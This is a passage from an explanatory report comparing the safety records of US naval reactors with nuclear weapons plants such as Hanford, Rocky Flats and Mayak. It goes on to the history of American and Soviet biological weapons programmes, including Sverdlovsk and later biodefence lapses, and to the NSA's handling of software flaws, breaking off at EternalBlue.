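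Trump wants China included in any new treaty, but China refuses because it has only about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have around 4,000 available for use. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has said that reviving the old agreements would hardly be useful and that Russia cannot ignore the British and French arsenals (Kommersant, *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США*).

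The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1963 test ban have no expiry date, and satellites can still count missile silos. But the number of warheads available for use grew in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The world total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the number available for use at about 9,745, of which 2,100 to 2,200 are on high alert. It adds that New START's expiry has ended official declarations of American and Russian deployments, leaving the public more dependent on outside estimates.

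## Naval reactors and bomb factories: two safety records in one nuclear programme

The US Navy's reactor programme and the factories that made America's nuclear weapons both grew out of the Manhattan Project, and both operated largely in secret. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army in 1947, paid for much of the work on both, as did the Department of Energy from the 1970s. Yet the Navy has never had a reactor accident, while cleaning up a single weapons site may cost more than half a trillion dollars. Because the two programmes had so much else in common, comparing them gives unusually good evidence of what makes a national-security programme safe.

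### The Navy's record

At the end of 2025 the Navy had 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear aircraft carriers and three moored training ships (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford's *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (2026)). A year earlier the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), usually called Naval Reactors, counted 97 reactors in operation. It has run 273 reactors in all, for more than 7,700 reactor-years (The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*). By April 2026 its ships had travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power (American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026)).

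The radiation figures are equally good. The Department of Energy requires a formal investigation board when an incident exposes someone to 10 rem or more, twice the annual limit for American workers. No naval incident has reached that level. The total dose to everyone in the programme in 2025 was about 2% of the 1966 peak, although the Navy now has 17% more nuclear ships. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that since 1971 all the ships and bases together have released less than 0.002 curies of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of shore. Samples taken near the Navy's two sunken nuclear submarines showed no leakage from the reactor fuel.

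The programme compiles these figures itself, but outsiders have checked some of them. Federal health researchers examined one shipyard's dose records in 1983 and judged them complete. The GAO reviewed the programme's laboratories for 14 months and found in 1991 that exposures were lower than at commercial nuclear plants. The Department of Veterans Affairs approved 128 claims for radiation injury from naval reactors in 2025, but the Navy considers every one unjustified and has left new veterans' claims out of its main table since 2023. Most of the claimants had received very small doses, so the Navy may be right, but it is not a neutral judge of claims about its own reactors.

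The Navy's lack of reactor accidents, like the lack of a nuclear war, does not rule out a substantial risk. With no accidents in 7,700 reactor-years, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 2,600 reactor-years at the 95% confidence level, or roughly one every 26 years for a fleet of 97 reactors. American power companies have had one major reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If the Navy's reactors were as dangerous as theirs, the Navy would still have had about a one-in-five chance of having no accidents. The programme's low radiation doses and the way it handles small faults are better reasons to think it is unusually safe.

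### How Naval Reactors works

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer and later an admiral, founded the programme in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so neither could overrule him by claiming that a reactor was the other's responsibility. When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an order to preserve the arrangement (Reagan Library (1982)). Under the order, one director heads both offices for eight years, although the secretaries of the Navy and of energy can agree to end the term early. The director must have technical experience of naval reactors. Congress later wrote the order into law.

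The director is responsible for a reactor from design to disposal, which makes it hard to pass a problem on to someone else. Admiral Frank Bowman, then the director, told Congress in 2003 that a junior engineer who worked on a component often ended up in charge of the same system years later (*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*). His senior managers averaged more than 25 years in the programme.

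The director also chooses the officers. The current director, Admiral William Houston, still interviews hundreds of candidates in person (Houston, 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*). New operators spend 24 weeks in a classroom and another 24 training on a working reactor. They must qualify again when they join a ship. Every officer must later pass an engineering examination set by headquarters. Even so, in 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for sharing the answers to qualification tests at its training reactors in South Carolina.

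NASA (2003) studied the programme for lessons it could apply to the space shuttle. It found that crews had to report any departure from normal operation, even a training mistake. The most serious reports go straight to the director, along with a plan to prevent a repeat. The GAO read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 reports from the programme's land-based reactors and found mostly blown fuses, loose wires and slips in procedure. Headquarters has also widened the definition of an "incident" as performance has improved, so that staff always have something to investigate. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the number of incidents useless for measuring progress.

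A proposed action goes to all the specialists it affects, and each must agree to it. If they cannot settle a dispute, the objectors write a dissent and the director hears both sides. The reactor safety section has no special veto, but radiation technicians must stop anyone working unsafely.

Naval Reactors manages its own projects, which reduces the pressure to meet the fleet's schedule. Bowman said that his engineers first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable, and only then considered cost and time. The main contractors receive a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing early. Under these rules, an objection can delay the work, whereas no objection delayed the Manhattan Project. NASA's account of Naval Reactors is based mainly on meetings with the organisation, and a Naval Reactors representative checked it, so it is better evidence of the rules than of how often people break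 them.

This independence is from the fleet, not from the programme. The civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews the safety analyses of new designs but does not license naval reactors. Naval Reactors also regulates its own ordinary workplace safety at the programme's laboratories, according to Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026), in *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*.

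### The Thresher and SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gives the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air pipes apparently froze and blocked them.

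The shipyard had a warning during the Thresher's last overhaul. Workers used ultrasound to test 145 of the submarine's about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of those tested were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

The Navy does not count the loss as a reactor accident, because the reactor itself did no harm. But a shutdown that protects a reactor can sink a submarine that needs power to climb. The Navy later changed its procedures so that crews could restart the reactor more quickly.

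Within two months the Navy had set up a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. The programme certifies only that a submarine can keep the sea out and return to the surface if flooding starts. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactors. SUBSAFE covers the design, material, manufacture and testing of every part that matters to those two aims. Workers must sign for their work and attach test results, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. It will not certify work without these records, even if the work is good. The engineers who set the requirements, the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and the office that audits the work are all independent of one another.

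Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. No certified submarine has been lost at sea (NAVSEA), though the Navy scrapped one, the Miami, after a shipyard worker set fire to it in dry dock in 2012. The comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect a little, since the earlier losses include some very primitive boats. Even so, the Navy would have lost about 20 more submarines at the old rate, and better technology is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

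SUBSAFE still nearly decayed. In the mid-1980s, Navy auditors found that past success had made people complacent and led them to treat requirements as goals. The Navy tightened the programme before another submarine sank.

### Other military reactors

Other armed forces ran reactors with much worse results. The US Army wanted small reactors to power remote bases, and tested a design called SL-1 in Idaho. On 3 January 1961 three servicemen were reassembling the machinery that moved its control rods, which slow the chain reaction. They needed to lift the central rod about four inches, but one of them lifted it about 20. Within a few thousandths of a second the reactor's power surged and flashed its cooling water into steam, and the explosion killed all three men. Nobody knows why he pulled the rod so far. But the designers had built a reactor in which lifting a single rod could start a runaway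 chain reaction, and its operators had kept it running although the rods often stuck.

The Soviet navy had a series of reactor accidents. Builders rushed to finish the K-19, one of its first nuclear missile submarines, and left out a backup cooling system. When the reactor lost its coolant in July 1961, the crew improvised one, and eight of the men who worked on it died of radiation sickness within a month. In 1968 a reactor accident killed nine men on the K-27, which used an experimental liquid-metal coolant. In 1985, workers refuelling a submarine at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, lifted the reactor's lid too far and pulled the control rods out with it, causing an explosion that killed ten people. The public learned little about these accidents until the Soviet Union was close to collapse.

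Military discipline was therefore not enough to make a reactor safe, and neither was a crew's fear for its own life.

### Hanford

The Manhattan Project built Hanford, in Washington state, to make plutonium. Its reactors turned some of the uranium in their fuel into plutonium, and workers then dissolved the fuel in acid to extract it. If they left the fuel to cool for about three months first, most of the radioactive iodine decayed. But the government wanted plutonium quickly, and workers often dissolved the fuel sooner. Hanford released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131, nearly all of it before 1948, and nobody warned the people who lived nearby. Iodine falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children.

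In December 1949 Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 more curies in an experiment called the Green Run. Operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, so that the military could practise detecting Soviet plutonium factories from the air. Residents found out in 1986, when the Department of Energy made thousands of pages of documents public. A large federal study later found no link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease. The harm may have been smaller than residents feared, but the officials who approved the release could not have known that.

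The liquid waste went into 177 underground tanks, which still hold about 56 million gallons. Dozens of the older tanks are thought to have leaked about a million gallons into the soil. The tanks were cheap and kept production going, but later governments had to pay for the clean-up. In 2025 the Department of Energy estimated that the remaining work would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. A plant that turns some of the waste into glass finally began operating that October.

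Naval Reactors has also left waste behind. Houston puts the office's environmental liabilities at about $7 billion, and ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026) reports a GAO figure of $6.5 billion. Each figure is less than 2% of the low estimate for Hanford alone.

### Rocky Flats

From 1952 the Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, shaped plutonium into the cores of nuclear weapons. Plutonium shavings can catch fire on their own in air. In September 1957 a fire burned through the filters that were supposed to keep plutonium inside the building, and in May 1969 another spread along a production line. Flammable plastic fed both fires, so the plant had not acted on one of the main lessons of the first.

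After the second fire, independent scientists tested the soil outside the fence and found plutonium. Most of it had come from drums of contaminated oil that had been leaking in an outdoor yard for years, not from the fire as the scientists had expected. Officials had known about the drums but had not told the public. The secrecy that kept weapon designs from foreign governments also prevented local people from asking about the drums.

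The Department of Energy was both the plant's customer and its regulator. For years it argued that the federal law on hazardous waste did not apply to its weapons plants, until a court ruled in 1984 that it did. On 6 June 1989 more than 70 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell, the company that ran the plant, pleaded guilty to ten such crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine.

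James Watkins, the energy secretary at the time of the raid, was a retired admiral who had worked for Rickover. Three weeks after the raid, he announced that at least 51% of the bonuses available to weapons contractors would depend on safety, health and the environment. Production had previously counted for more. The plant never resumed full production, and contractors finished cleaning it up in 2005 for about $7 billion. Some plutonium remains in the soil, and the central part of the site is still closed to the public.

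### Mayak

The Soviet Union's first plutonium plant, Mayak in the Urals, was under even more pressure to produce. From 1949 it poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream drank from. After the cooling system of a waste tank failed, the waste dried out, heated up and, on 29 September 1957, exploded, releasing about 20 million curies. Most of it fell near the plant, but a plume of about 2 million curies drifted over an area where some 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved about 1,000 of them within ten days and roughly 10,000 more over the next two years, mostly without telling them why.

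Mayak's existence was secret, and the Soviet government admitted the explosion only in 1989. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev had described it in a British magazine in 1976, but some Western nuclear experts refused to believe him. The CIA had collected reports of an accident years earlier but kept them classified. Hanford was storing similar waste in tanks, so Americans living nearby had good reason to want to know about the accident.

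### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

By the late 1980s Congress no longer trusted the Department of Energy to police its own weapons plants. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster drew attention to a Hanford reactor that also used graphite, and a series of investigations found ageing buildings and weak supervision. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency with five seats for experts chosen by the president. At a 2003 hearing the board said the underlying problem was that the department was owner, customer and regulator at once (Department of Energy's *Meeting Summary* (2003)).

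The board can inspect weapons plants, demand documents, hold hearings and make recommendations. The energy secretary has to accept or reject each recommendation publicly. If the board sees an immediate and severe danger, it must also tell the president. But it cannot license a plant, fine a contractor or order anyone to stop work, so its influence depends on access and publicity. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting what its staff could share with the board, and Congress responded by strengthening the board's right to information.

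In 2025 the board fell below the three members it needs for a quorum, and it entered 2026 with most of its seats empty.

Naval Reactors is the safest part of the American nuclear establishment and one of the parts with the least outside supervision. The law exempts it from oversight by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. In a letter to Naval Reactors, the board called the programme a model and noted that its people received much less radiation than those in the Energy Department as a whole (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2002).

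### Why the records differ

Naval Reactors and the weapons plants both regulated themselves, so outside regulation cannot easily explain the contrast between them. They differed in who could delay or stop work. Rickover and his successors could keep a reactor shut down, and their terms were long enough to outlast an impatient secretary. At Hanford and Rocky Flats, the same managers were responsible for both safety and output, and their superiors mainly asked about output. Self-regulation may be tolerable if the regulator has as much power and expertise as Naval Reactors had, but it depends heavily on who the director is. At the weapons plants, the main improvements came after courts, the FBI and Congress intervened.

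Familiar technology also helped the Navy. It tried a liquid-metal reactor in its second nuclear submarine, then settled on water-cooled reactors and refined them for decades. The weapons plants, by contrast, handled plutonium and acid on a scale nobody had attempted. However, most Soviet submarines also had water-cooled reactors, and Rocky Flats had worked with plutonium for 17 years when its second big fire broke out.

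A third explanation is the speed of feedback. A faulty pump on a submarine shows up on a gauge within minutes, and a report on it can reach every other ship with the same pump. A leaking tank at a bomb factory may go unnoticed for years, and any cancers it causes may take decades to appear.

The last explanation is that reactor accidents harm the operators. Naval crews live beside their reactors for two or three years at a time. An accident would also cost the Navy its access to some 150 foreign and overseas ports, so safety serves the Navy's military purpose. Many of Hanford's victims, by contrast, lived downwind or were not yet born. But the men on the K-19 and at SL-1 had as much to lose from an accident as American submariners did.

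| Programme | Could safety staff delay the work? | Familiar technology? | Did fault reports lead to repairs? | Were operators at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US naval reactors | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Soviet submarines | Rarely | Mostly | Often not | Yes |
| SL-1 | Not in practice | No | No | Yes |
| Hanford and Rocky Flats | Rarely | Only later | Often not | Yes, but neighbours were too |

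The power to delay work and the habit of acting on small faults are the explanations that best fit these cases. Four programmes are too few to prove that either factor improved safety, and the factors probably depend on one another, since a fault report is of little use to someone who cannot stop the work. Rickover warned Congress in 1979 against attributing his programme's success to any single factor.

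None of the accidents that these programmes prevented or suffered could have ended civilisation. Even the explosion at Mayak contaminated only a region. The Navy could therefore learn from disasters, as it did when it created SUBSAFE after 129 people died. The accident record of Naval Reactors is also not evidence about the risk that someone will fire the nuclear missiles on the Navy's 14 ballistic-missile submarines, which can carry 20 each.

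## Biological weapons: the American renunciation and the Soviet build-up

Biological weapons use living organisms, or the poisons they make, to cause illness. Some diseases can spread from person to person around the world, whereas a reactor accident contaminates a region. The United States developed biological weapons from 1943 until 1969 and then gave them up. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them but secretly built the largest programme in history.

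The US Army began its programme during the Second World War, when officials feared that Germany or Japan would use biological weapons first. Its scientists worked mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and a plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas could produce the weapons. Wampler (2001) recounts in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* that the scientists exposed volunteer soldiers to disease and used stand-ins for the real organisms in mock attacks on the New York subway and Washington's National Airport.

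### The review of 1969

On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected public criticism of them to grow. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and thousands of sheep had died in Utah the year before after the Army tested nerve gas nearby. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* presents Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons as a response to pressure over Vietnam. The declassified papers show that most of the officials involved also thought the weapons were of little use.

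In October, the National Security Council's staff judged that biological weapons were cheap but worked too slowly for a prompt retaliation, and that nobody could reliably predict or confine their effects. In an all-out war they would probably be redundant, because both sides would already be using nuclear weapons. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility" and that the political damage from keeping them would be unacceptable. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured research for defence alone, the most limited of four options that ranged up to a full arsenal.

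Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent similar arguments to his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. He also warned that the United States had nothing to gain from pioneering a cheap weapon of mass destruction. It already had nuclear weapons, which few countries could afford, whereas many could copy a biological weapon once someone had shown that it worked. The staff summary mentioned this danger only briefly, noting that nearly any industrial country could make such weapons.

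Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the minutes of the council's meeting on 18 November. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to keep the weapons. He argued that they cost only $7 million a year, that they might deter an enemy, and that reopening the Pine Bluff plant after a closure would take two or three years. Laird replied that they had no deterrent value. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, doubted that they were much use for retaliation, since they might take weeks to take effect. Wheeler then conceded that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, but said they wanted at least a minimal defensive research programme.

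Laird had another motive. He considered chemical weapons a necessary deterrent, and he complained that people who opposed biological weapons went on to oppose chemical ones. If the government gave up biological weapons, it could defend chemical ones more easily.

Nixon announced his decision on 25 November 1969. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) renounced every kind of biological warfare and limited future work to defensive research. It still allowed research into offensive uses where planners needed the results to design a defence. The memorandum kept chemical weapons as a deterrent, including the stocks in West Germany. Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970, and the Army destroyed its biological and toxin stocks over the next few years.

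The American renunciation is the clearest case of a security establishment giving up a dangerous technology on its own. The defence secretary asked for the review, recommended ending the programme and won approval within seven months, though no treaty, court or law required this. But the military barely wanted these weapons, and the country had thousands of nuclear weapons to fall back on. The decision is therefore much weaker evidence that a security establishment would give up a technology it valued.

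In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in defiance of the president's order.

### A treaty without inspectors

In 1969 Britain proposed a separate treaty against biological weapons. Earlier negotiations had always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together, and the Soviet Union objected to separating them until 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the Americans and Soviets then removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons.

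The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Satellite surveillance made missile limits possible, but it could not show whether a laboratory was making vaccines or weapons.

Nixon (1969) assured the public that limiting the American programme would not leave the country "vulnerable to surprise", because its intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries. But the briefing that the CIA's director, Richard Helms, had prepared for the November meeting opened with an admission that American knowledge of Soviet chemical and biological weapons was "very limited".

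Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to add monitoring to the convention. George W. Bush's administration rejected it in July 2001, partly because it feared that monitoring would expose its own confidential research on defending against biological weapons. It also feared for companies' trade secrets and doubted that monitoring would catch cheats.

### Why Moscow expanded its programme

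The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, when no other country had a programme. At the end of 1971, about four months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved an enormous expansion of the programme.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the decision mainly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Ovchinnikov wanted to rebuild Soviet genetics, which Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. He reportedly said that the party would give no money for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed considered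 him the most influential advocate of the new programme. Some of Smirnov's colleagues in the defence ministry thought that the existing programme achieved little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary.

Similar arguments had prevailed in Washington, where diplomats, a science adviser and even an outside biologist had a say. They failed in Moscow partly because secrecy left few people in a position to make them, and left the decision largely to people who stood to gain from the expansion. Zilinskas thinks that only a handful of officers on the General Staff knew about the programme. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left military questions to the defence ministry, and military intelligence routinely exaggerated what the Americans could do.

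Many people in the Soviet programme believed that the Americans were cheating too. The KGB told scientists in secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured the American weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Senior intelligence officers probably knew that the Americans had stopped, but they had little reason to tell their subordinates. Wampler suggests that revelations such as the CIA's secret stock helped to motivate the Soviet programme. The stock became public in 1975, too late to explain a decision made in 1971, though it may have made the programme easier to justify.

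American agencies had also encouraged the suspicion. Since 1965, the FBI and the Army had been feeding Moscow false information about chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of the year.

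The deception's effect is uncertain. In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that it may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax (reported in Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former officials and scientists that it had not influenced the decision to violate the convention. He noted that the available Central Committee papers never mention it, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are poor evidence about 1971. Both judgements could be right, because false reports might have enlarged one project without causing the whole programme. Whatever the effect, two American security agencies had worked against their president's policy for more than a year without the White House's knowledge.

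Soviet scientists also learned from genuine American work. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 had a recognisable forerunner in the American programme before 1969. Soviet designers apparently also copied technical details that the Pentagon had carelessly published. This strongly supports Meselson's warning about pioneering a weapon that others could copy, although he gave it too late to keep the earlier American work out of Soviet hands.

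### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Together with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, it ran 40 to 50 research and production sites. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the number of scientists, engineers and support staff at 65,000. At least seven or eight factories were ready to begin mass production if a major war seemed likely. Leitenberg found no evidence that the weapons could have reached the American mainland, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

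The Soviet government knew from experience that such work could endanger a city. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of a military institute near Moscow, unknowingly caught plague in an experiment, travelled into the city and infected two other people. All three died. Health officials contained the outbreak, and the government moved the institute to an island. After the Second World War, however, the military set up an anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals that had more than a million people by the 1970s.

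In April and May 1979, dozens of people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. British and West German newspapers later reported the outbreak, and American intelligence analysts went back to their satellite images from that spring. They found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, according to the National Security Archive. The images suggested an accident but did not prove what had caused the deaths.

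Meselson could investigate on site only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, but his team collected documents that officials had failed to confiscate, interviewed relatives of many of the dead, and worked with local pathologists who had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) maps the places where the victims had lived and worked. Most were in a narrow zone that ran from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, along the same line, farm animals had died of anthrax. Weather records showed that the wind had blown from the north, along the zone, on 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill. Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they bought it, whatever the direction of the wind. The researchers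 concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military site.

The finding is more persuasive because Meselson had earlier considered the meat story plausible. But according to the Meselson Archive, two Russian generals responsible for biological defence and disarmament continued to express doubt.

The exact death toll is unknown. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites Soviet reports of 96 cases and 66 deaths, witnesses who put the deaths at about 105, and an article that mentioned as many as a thousand. It attributes the release to workers removing a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replacing it. The cover story protected an illegal programme from foreign scrutiny and kept the people of Sverdlovsk from learning what had killed their relatives.

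### How the programme came to light

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main research institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989. The United States and Britain protested jointly in March 1990 and raised the matter with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Politburo papers show that he knew about it, although military officials habitually lied to him as well.

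In 1992, after pressure from the United States, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. He promised to close it and dismiss the officers who ran it, but they kept their jobs. That September, Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories, then dragged out talks on the arrangements until they ended in 1996. Western aid, including Cooperative Threat Reduction, helped convert many Biopreparat sites to civilian work. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders and that nobody could tell whether offensive work continued there. The US State Department has since concluded that Russia has an offensive programme, and it repeated that assessment in April 2025.

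Nixon's decision therefore did not persuade Moscow to stop. Keeping American weapons would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme either, since the two programmes had already run side by side for a quarter of a century. The renunciation removed the danger of accidents and leaks from the American offensive programme, and the convention made the Soviet one illegal. But there were no inspections, so the violation stayed hidden until a defector revealed it.

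### Biodefence since 2001

American scientists kept working on dangerous organisms after 1969 to defend against them. In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI spent years pursuing the wrong man, a scientist named Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, had acted alone. Ivins had helped the FBI analyse evidence. He had killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the case against him.

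*The Biosafety Research Road Map* states as fact that an employee of the Army institute sent the letters. The FBI's conclusion that Ivins sent them is plausible but unproven. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's claim that the anthrax came from a flask in Ivins's care, but that science alone could not prove where it came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the case, such as the unusual hours Ivins had worked in his laboratory before each posting.

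If the FBI was right, Ivins, a scientist in the American biodefence programme, carried out the deadliest biological attack in the country's history. Investigators suggested that he was worried about the future of his anthrax vaccine, and the attacks did revive interest in it. Federal spending on biodefence rose from several hundred million dollars a year to several billion, which paid for more laboratories and gave more people access to dangerous organisms. In 2009 the GAO reported that no federal agency was responsible for judging how many such laboratories the country needed or what risks they created.

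The Pentagon's own safety record was poor. The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent other laboratories anthrax it believed it had killed, for uses such as testing detectors. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that its sample was alive. The Pentagon eventually found that 575 shipments of live anthrax had gone to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world over more than ten years. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, although some workers took antibiotics as a precaution. Army investigators blamed complacency at Dugway, among other failings.

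Civilian laboratories made similar mistakes. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the government's main public-health agency, may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax that they thought was dead. Military control therefore cannot fully explain these mistakes. Secrecy probably doesn't either, since Dugway sent its samples to outside laboratories for years before anyone noticed the mistake.

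Unlike Hanford and Rocky Flats in their early decades, the Army's biodefence laboratories have an outside civilian regulator, the CDC, that can stop their work over safety. In July 2019 it ordered the institute at Fort Detrick to halt research on the most dangerous organisms, partly because of problems with treating waste water. The institute resumed limited work that November. The CDC was not infallible either, and had an accident of its own in 2014.

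Biodefence has also produced medical benefits. Scientists at Fort Detrick developed an early anthrax vaccine in the 1950s, and researchers there later helped to test an Ebola vaccine that Canadian government scientists had invented. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, awarded Moderna up to $25 million to work on mRNA, the technology the company used seven years later in its Covid-19 vaccine. Companies and civilian agencies might have paid for some of this work anyway, but few customers other than governments want vaccines for rare diseases.

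The record on detection is weaker. From 2003 the government placed air samplers in American cities under a programme called BioWatch. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office found that the Department of Homeland Security, which ran the programme, lacked reliable information about what BioWatch could detect.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, until officials had written a new oversight policy. In August the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, withdrawing civilian support from a technology the Pentagon had helped to develop. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using artificial intelligence to verify compliance. He did not explain how such a system would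 get reliable information from closed military laboratories like Russia's.

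## The National Security Agency, software flaws and encryption standards

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign computers and communications to gather intelligence, and it also helps protect American ones. These tasks conflict because governments, companies and hospitals around the world now run much of the same software, so the agency can't fix a flaw at home and leave it open abroad. Theft is also a greater danger than it was for biological weapons, because anyone can copy a stolen hacking tool in seconds, while someone who steals the recipe for a weapon still needs a laboratory to make it.

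The conflict is sharpest for a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. If the NSA keeps such a flaw secret, it can use it against foreign targets, but criminals and rival states may also discover it or steal the tool that exploits it. If the agency tells the software's maker, everyone who installs the patch becomes safer, including the agency's targets.

Keeping a software flaw secret can sometimes reduce a larger danger. Stuxnet, a computer worm that exploited four zero-days, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. It was reportedly a joint American and Israeli operation, though neither government has officially admitted it. Analysts disagree about how much it delayed Iran, but slowing a nuclear programme without bombing it is a benefit. The worm also spread beyond its target to tens of thousands of other computers, mostly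 without harming them.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked thousands of the agency's documents. A panel that President Obama appointed in response recommended moving the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency. Obama kept that work at the NSA, and in 2016 the agency merged its defensive and intelligence-gathering directorates. It created a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019, and in January 2020 it publicly took credit for reporting a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft.

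### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Microsoft Windows shares files over a network. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years and that the intelligence it gathered was "unreal" (Nakashima and Timberg, *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose*, 2017). Some officials had asked whether the flaw was so dangerous that the agency should report it to Microsoft, but the NSA kept the flaw secret.

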